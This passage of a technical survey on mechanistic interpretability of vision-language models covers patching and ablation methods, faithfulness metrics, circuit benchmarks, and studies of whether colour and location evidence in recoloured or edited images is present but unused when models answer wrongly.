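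The shortcut can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose a single number describes a head's output, 0 for the yellow banana and 1 for the blue one. The logit difference rises by 3 as this number goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. If the target run is the blue banana, the gradient there is zero, so the estimate is also zero, even though patching in the yellow value would lower the logit difference by 3.

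Integrated gradients, which Hanna and colleagues added to the method, reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over $k$ blends of the two inputs:

$$\mathrm{IE}(c) \approx (a_S - a_T)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left.\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a}\right|_{e \,=\, e_S + \frac{i}{k}(e_T - e_S)}$$

Here $e_S$ and $e_T$ are the input vectors of the two runs. With five steps, and assuming that the head's output changes linearly with the blend, the gradients in the example are 6, 6, 0, 0 and 0. The method averages these to estimate a drop of 2.4, while the true drop is 3. Nikankin and colleagues also used five steps. For a VLM, the blended inputs don't correspond to any real photograph, so some of the gradients come from states that never occurred in training.

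In tests on six language tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found clear gains over the plain version. On matching verbs to subjects, the plain version's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 connections. But on the two-names task, exact patching soon found circuits that kept more than 80% of the model's performance, while both approximations levelled off at about 60%. Nanda recommended attribution patching for exploring and narrowing down hypotheses, and that still seems the right use for it. The parts it finds then need to be tested with real interventions.

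### Testing one connection

Suppose head A in layer 15 and head B in layer 22 both matter for the blue banana. A may pass the colour to B, which then writes "blue" into the final position. Or A may write "blue" itself, and B may only read A's output and strengthen or weaken the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

Path patching can separate them because the residual stream is a sum. Leaving out rescaling, B reads the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts. We run the yellow banana and replace one term of that sum, for B only:

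$$\text{input}_B = z_A^{\text{blue}} + \sum_{u \neq A} z_u^{\text{yellow}}$$

Every other part still receives A's yellow output. If the answer moves towards "blue", the connection from A to B carries colour information. To test whether A also affects the answer directly, we can then make the same replacement only in the sum that produces the final scores. If A affects the answer only through B, this second patch won't change it.

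Chains of several parts are harder to test. The number of routes from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing every route is often impractical (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

### What takes the place of a removed part?

When we ablate a head, the rest of the network still expects a vector from it. Each choice of substitute can distort the result in its own way:

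| Method | What the rest of the model receives | Possible artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a vector of zeros | an unfamiliar state, and the loss of information that is the same for every input |
| Mean ablation | the part's average output over a set of inputs | an average that no real input produces, and a result that depends on the set |
| Counterfactual ablation | the part's output on a paired input, such as the yellow banana | evidence for the rival answer, and no test of anything the two inputs share |
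| Attention knockout | the output of a head that can't read chosen positions, such as the image tokens | extra attention to the remaining positions |

Setting a head's output to zero, called zero ablation, could ruin the answer even if the head had nothing to do with colour. The head may add nearly the same vector for every input, and later layers may have come to depend on that vector. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, treats zero ablation as a fallback for when no contrasting pair is available.

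In *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues prefer counterfactual ablation because it gives each part a value that the model actually produces. As with patching in general, anything the two inputs share stays in place. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a small transformer whose weights they compiled from a program, so that they knew how it worked. One of its connections carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which preserves it.

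Both answers are valid because the two methods test different things. In the banana example, counterfactual ablation only requires the circuit to include the parts that produce "blue" rather than "yellow", while zero ablation also requires the parts that recognise a question about colour.

Attention knockout is more selective. It can stop a head from attending to the image while the head still attends to the question, which makes it useful for VLMs. Kadir and Sonntag implement it by subtracting 10,000 from the head's scores for the image tokens before softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The weights must still add up to 1, so the weights on the other tokens grow. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the image, 30% to the question and 10% to the first token, then after the knockout it gives 75% to the question and 25% to the first token. The model's answer might therefore change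 because the head can no longer attend to the image or because it now attends too much to the question. Knockout also doesn't remove visual information that other heads have already moved to text positions.

### Faithfulness

Once the ablation method is fixed, the circuit gets a score. Let $m$ be the average logit difference between the right answer and its rival. Then the faithfulness of circuit $C$ in model $M$ is

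$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ comes from the full model, $m(C)$ from the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ from the model with everything ablated. In an invented example, the full model's logit difference is 4.2, ablating everything leaves 0.2, and the circuit alone reaches 3.4. Faithfulness is (3.4 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2) = 3.2/4.0 = 0.8. (This circuit would narrowly fail the test that Nikankin and colleagues set, which requires more than 80%.)

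The meaning of a faithfulness score depends on the fully ablated model's logit difference. In the example, this is near zero, so the model has almost no preference between the colours. Under counterfactual ablation, the fully ablated model behaves as if it had received the yellow banana, and its logit difference might be −2. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, a circuit with a logit difference of 0 gets a faithfulness of (0 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.33, even though it favours neither blue nor yellow.

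The faithfulness score also depends on how results are averaged across pictures. Suppose the logit difference is 0 when everything is ablated, the full model scores 4 on one picture and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives a faithfulness of 2/2.25, or 0.89. Averaging the two ratios gives 1.38, because the second picture's small denominator raises its ratio to 2.

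Scores above 1 are possible because models contain parts that push against the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out can outperform the model it is supposed to explain. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that finding half of the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones can look like a complete explanation. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, both computed over circuits of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of connections kept:

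$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F(C_k)\right|dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, so a circuit scores worse for any difference, even if it outperforms the model. CMD is better suited to explaining why a VLM calls a blue banana yellow, because the components of interest are those that contribute to the wrong answer.

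### Sufficient, necessary or neither

A faithfulness test shows whether a circuit is sufficient under the chosen ablation. To test whether the model needs the circuit, we ablate the circuit and leave everything else intact. Copying the circuit's activations from the blue run into the yellow run also tests sufficiency, but Miller and colleagues explain that this test is looser because the copied signal can continue through connections outside the circuit.

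Lietzow and colleagues tested sufficiency with patching and necessity with zero ablation, removing heads first one at a time and then as a group. They counted an answer as changed only if the model switched to the competing colour. This gives some protection against the artefacts of zero ablation, because a model that was merely damaged could just as easily produce an unrelated word.

Removing heads as a group matters because of redundancy. Suppose heads A and B both carry "blue" to the last position, and either signal is enough for the later layers:

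| What we remove | Logit difference, blue minus yellow | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4.2 | blue |
| head A | 3.9 | blue |
| head B | 3.9 | blue |
| heads A and B | −1.5 | yellow |

Removing either head alone has an effect of 0.3, but removing both has an effect of 5.7. A ranking based on single removals would place both heads below a minor head with an effect of 0.5. Testing all pairs is rarely practical, since a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 of them. Patching from the blue run into the yellow run would reveal both heads.

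Redundancy also means there may be no single smallest circuit. A circuit with A but not B could pass the faithfulness test, and so could one with B but not A, in which case neither circuit would be necessary. Hanna and colleagues therefore want circuits to be both faithful and complete, with no important part missing, but they acknowledge that completeness is hard to test.

Self-repair resembles redundancy from the outside, but it involves later parts of the model changing their output because an earlier part is missing, whereas a redundant head does the same thing whether or not its partner is present. On the two-names task, for instance, disabling a head that copies the right name causes backup heads to start copying it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which later parts compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that adds 3.0 to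 the logit difference would reduce the difference by only 0.9.

Path patching can reveal the repair. We remove the head's output only from the sum that produces the final scores, and the later parts still receive it as usual. They therefore don't compensate for its loss, and the logit difference falls by the full 3.0. Self-repair is mainly a problem for tests of necessity, because a faithfulness test also ablates any backup parts outside the circuit.

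### Two results that weaken the evidence

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then re-tested the best-known circuit, the one for the two-names task in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, using mean ablation of whole parts at specific token positions. The score rose when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole parts, and fell when they used counterfactual values or ablated at every position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Averaging over more prompts also gave higher scores. The scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases.

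These results don't show that the circuit is wrong. Some of the procedures suit it better than others, and a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by ablating connections. But a figure such as "87% faithful" means little unless the reader knows which procedure produced it, and scores from studies with different procedures aren't comparable.

The choice of paired input has a similar influence. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to find circuits without paired inputs. They collect gradients from several paraphrases of the same prompt, find the directions these gradients share, and rank each part of the model by how much it contributes to those directions. On the two-names task, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. However, their evaluation still replaces activations with values from corrupted prompts, so the choice of pairing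 still affects the circuit's score. They tested only two small text models.

People hope to use circuits to choose where to edit a model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact is the place where it is stored. They took 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, and used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer carried each fact. Then they used an editing method called ROME to overwrite each fact at various layers.

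The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite (correlation −0.13). The tracing used noise, which has its own problems, but zeroing activations instead led to the same conclusion.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions, not that tracing is useless. They studied short factual prompts and edits to MLP weights, so the result may not carry over directly to attention heads that process images. Still, it fits the earlier point that a head can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on it.

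### Controls

The first safeguard is to test the circuit on examples that were not used to find it, as Nikankin and colleagues did. Mueller and colleagues go further on the two-names task, with a private test set whose names and objects appear in none of the public training examples. A circuit that depends on particular words should do worse on this set.

Random controls show how much damage to expect from removing any set with the same number of parts. For heads, the usual control is a matched random set, with as many heads in each layer as the set under test. One random set isn't enough. Kadir and Sonntag forced sets of heads to attend either to the region with the right answer or to a wrong one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer differed between the two cases. Among single matched random sets, that difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so the same discovered heads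 could have looked excellent or worthless depending on which random set they were compared with.

The number of draws also limits the strength of the conclusion. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the discovered one, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

The smallest possible $p$ is 0.5 with one random set, 0.048 with 20, and 0.004 with 250. Kadir and Sonntag used 250 random sets to test their two strongest sets. Both beat every random set, but some other visual heads did no better than chance.

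Comparison with matched random heads can't rule out every kind of general damage, because the discovered heads may be more important than average for all tasks. To check for this, Kadir and Sonntag stopped heads from reading the image and measured how far the answer's probability fell on a picture question and on a question that the text alone could answer. With the discovered heads blocked, it fell by 0.112 more on the picture question. With sets of heads chosen to cause general damage, such as heads that mostly read text, it fell by at most 0.010 more. The text question could register damage, because blocking those sets from reading the text lowered the probability of its answer by 0.23 to 0.78.

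The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark makes some of these controls standard. It compares methods for finding circuits on four text tasks: a task involving two names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can directly check the connections a method finds. A second track tests methods for locating a single concept, such as the carried digit in addition.

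On CMD, where 0 is perfect, random circuits scored about 0.7 and the best method for each model and task scored between 0 and 0.18. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. Exact patching of every connection scored 0.02 on the two-names task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also note that it scores each connection separately, so it may not predict the effect of removing many together.

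A shared task extended the benchmark later in 2025, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign. Its CMD matched or beat the best earlier score in four of the nine combinations of model and task it entered, and was at most 0.03 worse in four others. In the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, against 0.09 for the best earlier method. Several circuits had a CPR well above 1. One series of circuits in Gemma-2 reached 3.2, which means they favored the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did.

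The benchmark and the shared task use the same four language models, and neither includes a VLM. Nikankin and colleagues used the benchmark's faithfulness formula for their image circuits, but there is no common set of images, paired inputs and random controls for comparing their circuits with others.

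## Where does the visual evidence sit, and is it there when the answer is wrong?

Knowing where the colour information is helps in finding the heads in a colour circuit. In a LLaVA-style model, attention heads carry the information that the banana is blue from the image tokens to the last position of the prompt, either directly or through the question tokens. Studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about which route models use, and work from 2026 explains much of the disagreement.

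Knowing where the visual evidence sits also helps explain errors. If a model calls the blue banana yellow and its activations contain no trace of blue, it needs better vision. If they do encode blue, the problem is how the model uses that information.

### Three accounts from 2024

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 on simple photographs with one small target object, keeping only those in which the model failed to detect the object when noise covered it. They then replaced some image tokens with an average token and asked the model for a description. Replacing the tokens over the object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing 40 random tokens removed it from 2%, and replacing the 40 that a gradient method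 ranked highest removed it from 49%. So information about an object enters the backbone mostly through the image tokens at the object's location.

The image tokens also become more word-like in later layers. When Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to them, 24% of the positions over a large object decoded to the object's name in the best layer. Some tokens over a patterned sweater decoded to the beginning of "diamond".

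To find the next step, they stopped the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Blocking this attention in layers 15 to 24 left 82% of the model's performance, and blocking it in every layer left 67%. They concluded that the last position extracts information about the object directly from the image tokens in the middle-to-late layers. However, the model kept two-thirds of its performance without this route, so it must have another one.

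Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found the other route, in which image information reaches the last position through the question's tokens. They blocked attention in LLaVA-1.5-13B, nine layers at a time, on six types of question about photographs. Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image in the first few of the 40 layers cut the probability of the right answer by about 60%. Blocking it around layer 10 caused a second drop, of about 21% on four of the six types. The first drop came mainly from image patches outside the objects relevant to the question, and the second from the objects themselves. Blocking attention from the last position to the question cut the probability by up to 30% in the middle layers, but blocking its attention to the image had little effect. In this account, general information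 about the picture moves into the question's tokens first, followed by the relevant details.

*What's in the Image?* (2024) supports the idea that the question's tokens hold a lot of visual information. When its experiments blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image, the models could still describe it using the information that the question's tokens had collected.

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied questions that also need stored facts, such as which city the building in a photograph is in. Adding noise to hundreds of image tokens disrupted the model so much that restoring single layers had little effect. They therefore changed the text instead, replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" so that the picture no longer mattered, and copied activations back from the original run.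 The MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects in LLaVA-7B, compared with those in layers 4 to 7 in the text-only model with the same architecture, which was tested on text versions of the questions.

Basu and colleagues also calculated how much each image token contributed to the phrase "this building". Most of the contribution came from roughly the last 36 image tokens. This suggested that these tokens summarise the picture, but the calculation was not an intervention. Neo and colleagues tested the idea by stopping the last row of image tokens from attending to the others, and performance didn't change at all. That is good evidence that the backbone doesn't assemble a summary there when naming objects, though the image encoder may already have put one there.

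### The route depends on the task

Salazar and colleagues, whose July 2026 study showed that naming an object uses the direct route in Qwen3-VL-4B, also tested two other tasks. One was to say where an object is in relation to another, and the second was to say where a single object is in the picture. They replaced the activations of all the question's tokens, at every layer, with those from a run on a picture with a different answer. The image tokens and the question's tokens then disagreed, so the model's answer showed which of them it relied on. They also ran attention knockouts on the same tasks:

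| Task | Pictures | Answers that follow the question's tokens | Accuracy change when the last position can't read the image | Accuracy change when the question can't read the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | coloured shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming | photographs | 3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | coloured shapes | 98% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relation between two objects | photographs | 91% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
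| Position of one object | coloured shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position of one object | photographs | 90% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Information about relations between objects passes through the question tokens, but information about a single object's position does so only in photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have to find the object first when the scene is cluttered. The results were similar in the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

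The knockouts alone would have missed the direct route, because the model can use the question's tokens instead. Salazar and colleagues conclude that a knockout shows whether a model can work without a route, while patching between intact pictures shows which route it normally uses. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results from blocking access to the image.

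The prompt also affects the route. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted naming towards the question's tokens, but rewording the question made no difference. This could explain part of the conflict between the 2024 studies. Three of the six question types in Zhang and colleagues' study included the possible answers in the question ("wood or metal?"), and the only type with any visible direct flow from the image gave no options.

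The two methods still disagree for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Salazar and colleagues report that patching gave broadly the same pattern in this model. But knocking out attention from the question to the image cut its accuracy at naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, exactly what it scored with no picture. Perhaps the last position can retrieve the relevant visual information only if the question tokens have already taken in information from the image, or perhaps the knockout leaves this older model in a state it can't handle.

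Video questions provide a further test because the model has to compare whole sentences with what it saw. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, gave two models of 7 billion parameters 16 frames of a video and two Italian descriptions that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. They then stopped one part of the prompt at a time from reading the video:

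| Part that can't read the video | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| the instruction "Choose the correct description" | 5 to 9% |
| one of the two descriptions | 11 to 25% |
| instruction and both descriptions | 19 to 26% |
| the answer | 3 to 8% |

When all the user's text was blocked, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on spatial details fell from 67% to about 55%, close to the 54% it scored without any video. So the visual information enters mainly while the model processes the candidate answers. Within those answers, blocking the nouns usually had one of the largest effects. The instruction mattered little, which is unsurprising because, unlike a question about a banana, it mentions nothing the model could look up in the video.

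Questions about the order of events behaved differently, but those results are hard to interpret because both models scored below 50% even with the video, and almost always preferred the wrong description when the right one contained "while". Testa and colleagues' layer-by-layer curves come from the logit lens, so they show the layer at which a preference becomes readable, not the layer at which the model takes in information from the video. Their knockouts can't identify that layer either, because each one covered all layers at once.

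Two other studies also found that text or later inputs act as intermediaries. In *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026), the tokens of earlier questions about a scene passed visual context on to later questions. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found that when several inputs were interleaved, information from the candidates and the question gathered at a later reference item, and the last position read it from there. Searching only the image tokens and the last position for a grounding circuit would miss all of these routes.

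### Ten models and 493 recoloured objects

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, by Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, tests whether the visual evidence is still present in the model when it gets an object's colour wrong. The experiments use ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters and 493 recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact.

The first step was to follow the two colours through the layers with the logit lens at the last position. At each layer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the highest score among six spellings of "blue" and the highest among six spellings of "yellow". They called the first layer at which the image's colour moved ahead, and stayed ahead in the next layer, the crossover. The last two columns of this table come from a patching test on 100 pictures per model:

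| Model | Crossover, share of depth | Image's colour ahead at the end | Answers flipped by patching all positions | Answers flipped by patching image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 7B | 36% | 91% | 82 | 83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 40% | 82% | 60 | 58 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42% | 91% | 78 | 77 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 52% | 91% | 73 | 73 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 60% | 96% | 68 | 67 |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 92% | not run | not run |
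| InternVL2 8B | 66% | 58% | 63 | 51 |
| InternVL2 26B | 37% | 87% | 72 | 72 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71% | 75% | 82 | 57 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 57% | 96% | 84 | 84 |

A model can cross over early and still be unreliable. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2 8B cross over at similar depths, but the image's colour finishes ahead for 96% of objects in one and 58% in the other. The larger InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL models cross over earlier and follow the image more often than the small ones. The order of the models changed on questions about which of two objects is bigger. But asking "Which is smaller?" gave only 48 to 54% agreement, so those answers may depend more on keywords than on the picture.

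In the second step, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared successes with failures by measuring how far the internal vectors for the recoloured picture were from those for the ordinary one, shortly before the crossover. If poor vision caused the failures, this distance should be smaller in failures than in successes. Across the ten models, the average distance in successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average in failures. Six models showed no significant difference, and in three of the other four the distance was larger in failures.

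They also trained probes on seven of the models. A probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One-tenth of the way through the network, AUC was already between 0.865 and 1. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between pictures where the model answered with the colour in the image and pictures where it answered with the usual colour. For Qwen2-VL, average confidence was 0.905 when the model answered correctly and 0.909 when it didn't.

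This is fairly strong evidence that failures on recoloured objects don't come from a weaker visual signal. It is weaker evidence that the signal encodes "blue" specifically, because the distance responds to any difference between the two pictures. The paper acknowledges that probes trained on specific colour labels would be a more targeted test.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the final gap between the two colours' scores predicts how often a model succeeds ($\rho = 0.85$ across seven models), while the strength of the encoding does not ($\rho = 0.20$). They count a success when the image's colour has the higher score in the final layer, so the first correlation holds almost by definition and can't show where or why the usual colour wins.

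### What the patches show

In the third step, a causal test, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied internal states from the run on the ordinary yellow banana into the run on the blue one, at a layer chosen from the crossover analysis. Replacing the states at all positions flipped 60–84% of the answers to the usual colour. Replacing only those at the last position flipped 0–1%, and replacing only those at the text tokens flipped 0–2%.

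The method nearly guarantees the first result, because patching every position of a LLaVA-style model at any layer reproduces the source run's answer. A high flip rate is therefore not evidence that a small circuit is at the crossover. The paper attributes some of the answers that didn't flip to redundancy across layers, but patching every position leaves no other place where information about the blue could remain.

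The direction of the flips is also ambiguous. "Yellow" is the usual colour of a banana, but it is also the colour in the picture that the inserted states came from. The patched model may be reporting the colour in that picture rather than returning to prior knowledge. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress that no answer flipped towards the altered colour, but none of the inserted states came from a recoloured picture, so nothing pushed answers in that direction. Inserting states from a picture of a green banana would separate the two readings. An answer of "green" would mean that the patch carried visual evidence, while "yellow" would mean that it had triggered the prior.

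Replacing only the image tokens is more informative because it leaves the question and the last position untouched. In the LLaVA models, Janus-Pro and the three larger models, this had nearly the full effect, so the layers after the crossover still take the colour from the image tokens. It had 70% of the effect in Qwen2-VL 7B and 81% in InternVL2 8B, although replacing the text tokens did nothing in either. Some of the information about blue had probably already reached the text positions, where it could keep the answer "blue" after the image tokens were replaced but couldn't override the image tokens. The experiment locates the colour among hundreds of image tokens, which hold most of the model's information about the picture, but it doesn't identify the heads that retrieve it.

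The last-position result also shows a limit of the logit lens. At the crossover, the last position already favours "blue", yet replacing its state with one from the yellow run has almost no effect, presumably because later layers read the image tokens again and restore "blue". The answer therefore becomes readable at the crossover before it is final.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that patching the last token "fails" in VLMs. This holds at the layers they tested, but it can't hold at every layer, because the model computes its answer from the last position's final state. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, patched that position at each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They used 197 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three, and copied states from the edited picture's run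 into the ordinary one's. The average shift towards the edited count was 0.067 logits at the input of layer 27, 0.227 after that layer's attention step and 0.301 at the end of the network. About three-quarters of the final effect is therefore present at the last position after layer 27's attention step adds information from other positions.

These shifts are small. The model gave the edited count for only 6 of the 197 edited pictures, so its outputs for the two pictures in a pair hardly differed. The experiment shows when the image's weak influence reaches the last position, but not what keeps that influence weak.

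### Decodable and usable

Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to read the count at the last position. When the model gave the usual count for an edited picture, the probes assigned the correct count more than 50% probability at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. So evidence of the correct count was often present, but much less consistently than the colour results might suggest. Changes in the probes' readings had little relation to changes in the output until the last third of the network.

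*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) estimates the share of errors on ordinary photographs in which the model holds the evidence but fails to use it. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 images. Their probe applies the logit lens to the image tokens over an object and checks whether words for the correct attribute rank above the alternatives. It counts the evidence as present only if it detects both the object and the attribute. By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were failures to use evidence the model held.

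A probe can be wrong in either direction, so Veikherman and colleagues derived bounds. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with usable evidence, $q$ the share in which the probe finds nothing, and $q_-$ the share in which it finds nothing after the experimenter obscures the object, for instance by blurring it. If the obscured pictures are a conservative stand-in for missing evidence, then

$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{q}{q_-}$$

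A probe that reported evidence everywhere would report it as often in the obscured pictures as in the clear ones, and the bound would be zero. The actual bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For Qwen, $q$ is 0.30, so a bound of 0.61 implies that $q_-$ was roughly 0.77. The probe therefore still reported evidence in about a quarter of the errors after the object was obscured, either because some information remained or because the probe guessed well.

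A probe can predict an object's usual colour from the object's identity. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) recovered objects' usual colours from grayscale pictures. A probe that finds "yellow" in an ordinary photograph of a banana may therefore be detecting that the object is a banana, rather than detecting its colour. Recoloured objects avoid this problem because their usual colour is the wrong answer.

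A probe can also miss evidence that is there. For five concepts in *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), the model answered at least 93% of questions correctly, while the best of three simple readouts reached at most 67%. Several of these concepts concerned a small part of a person, such as the hair, and averaging over all of the person's image tokens may have diluted the evidence.

Even when a probe correctly identifies the colour, the model's later layers may not use the direction in which the probe found it. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that a gap between the probe's result and the model's answer may simply come from a general bias towards certain outputs. If correcting for that bias closes the gap, there was no deeper failure to use the evidence.

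### A click one patch too low

The same problem appears in a different kind of task. UI-TARS 1.5 is a VLM that operates computers by outputting the coordinates of a click. *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Neo, Zheng and colleagues, tested it on pictures of a single coloured square against a plain grey background. The model had to click on the square, which always filled exactly one of the picture's 289 patches. Over 1,445 pictures, it clicked on the right patch 413 times (28.6%) and on the patch directly below 837 times (57.9%). It assigned high probability to the coordinate digits it output even when they were wrong.

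Linear probes recovered the square's true location to within 10 pixels on average around layer 14, close enough to choose the right 28-pixel patch. Probes for the location the model would click were off by 16 to 20 pixels. Patching between two pictures with the square in different places had a strong effect in layers 21 to 25 at a single position, the marker that opens the coordinates. Neo, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold an accurate location and later layers corrupt it. They also speculate that the model learned from real interfaces to click slightly below whatever stands out.

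The first part of this is plausible, but the probes are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the errors are the same shift of one patch. If the model represented only the shifted location, a linear probe trained on true locations could learn to subtract 28 pixels and would appear to have found the true location. The shift isn't constant, which is some reason to think the model adds it later. The patching experiment can't settle this, because it compared two locations rather than a correct click and an incorrect one. Patching from a picture with a correct click into one with a low click, for squares in the same place but of different colours, would come closer to isolating the error.

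### Does strengthening the evidence help?

If the evidence is present but too weak to determine the answer, amplifying it should correct errors. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object's region, which corrected errors twice as often when their probe had found the evidence as when it hadn't. So the probe detects something the model can use, at least some of the time.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. They computed the average difference between the activations for recoloured and ordinary pictures, using 200 objects, and added it at every position. A second version used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes an activation as a combination of a few learned features, to strengthen 50 features linked to the recoloured pictures and weaken 50 linked to the ordinary ones. They tested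 three models on the other 293 objects:

| Model | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 86.0% | 88.1% | 6 | 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 83.6% | 87.4% | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.4% | 91.8% | 11 | 1 |

The largest gain was 3.8 points, a net improvement of eleven answers, at the best of five layers. Most errors remained in all three models. InternVL2's starting accuracy is far above the 58% in the crossover analysis, so the two experiments evidently scored answers differently. Since the added vector points from ordinary pictures towards recoloured ones, it may make the model more likely to name unusual colours in general. Testing it on ordinary bananas would show whether the model starts to misname their colour.

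Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, it gained 3.4 to 3.8 points at layer 3 but at most 0.3 at the crossover.

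## Which attention heads fetch information from the image?

To find the heads that carry information such as the banana's blue color out of the image tokens, researchers usually start with attention patterns. They take images where the relevant region is already known, score each head by how much it attends to that region, and keep the highest-scoring heads. They then intervene on those heads and check whether the model's answer changes.

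Scoring heads by their attention weights takes far less compute than patching them one by one, because a single run gives the weights of every head. Like any attention map, though, the scores only identify candidates, and the evidence has to come from intervening on those heads. Steering forces the heads to attend to a region the experimenter chooses, which tests whether they can redirect the answer. Masking disables the heads or blocks their attention to the image, which tests whether the model needs them.

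### The score and its three choices

Park and colleagues showed that most published scores fit one formula. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the score is

$$\bar{\Theta}_{l,h} = \Omega_{s}\left[\frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t \in Q_s}\Phi_{j \in K_s}\big[\alpha_{l,h}(t,j)\big]\right]$$

Here $s$ is one example, $\alpha_{l,h}(t,j)$ is the attention that the head sends from position $t$ to position $j$, and $K_s$ is the set of image tokens that overlap the relevant region. That leaves three choices:

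- The query tokens $Q_s$ are the positions whose attention counts. They can be the words of the question, the last token of the prompt, or the tokens of the answer as the model writes it.
- The aggregation over the region, $\Phi$, can add up the attention on the region. Alternatively, it can record a 1 if the head's most-attended image token lies inside the region and a 0 if it doesn't.
- The aggregation over samples, $\Omega$, can average the scores of all examples or count how often a head makes the top of the list.

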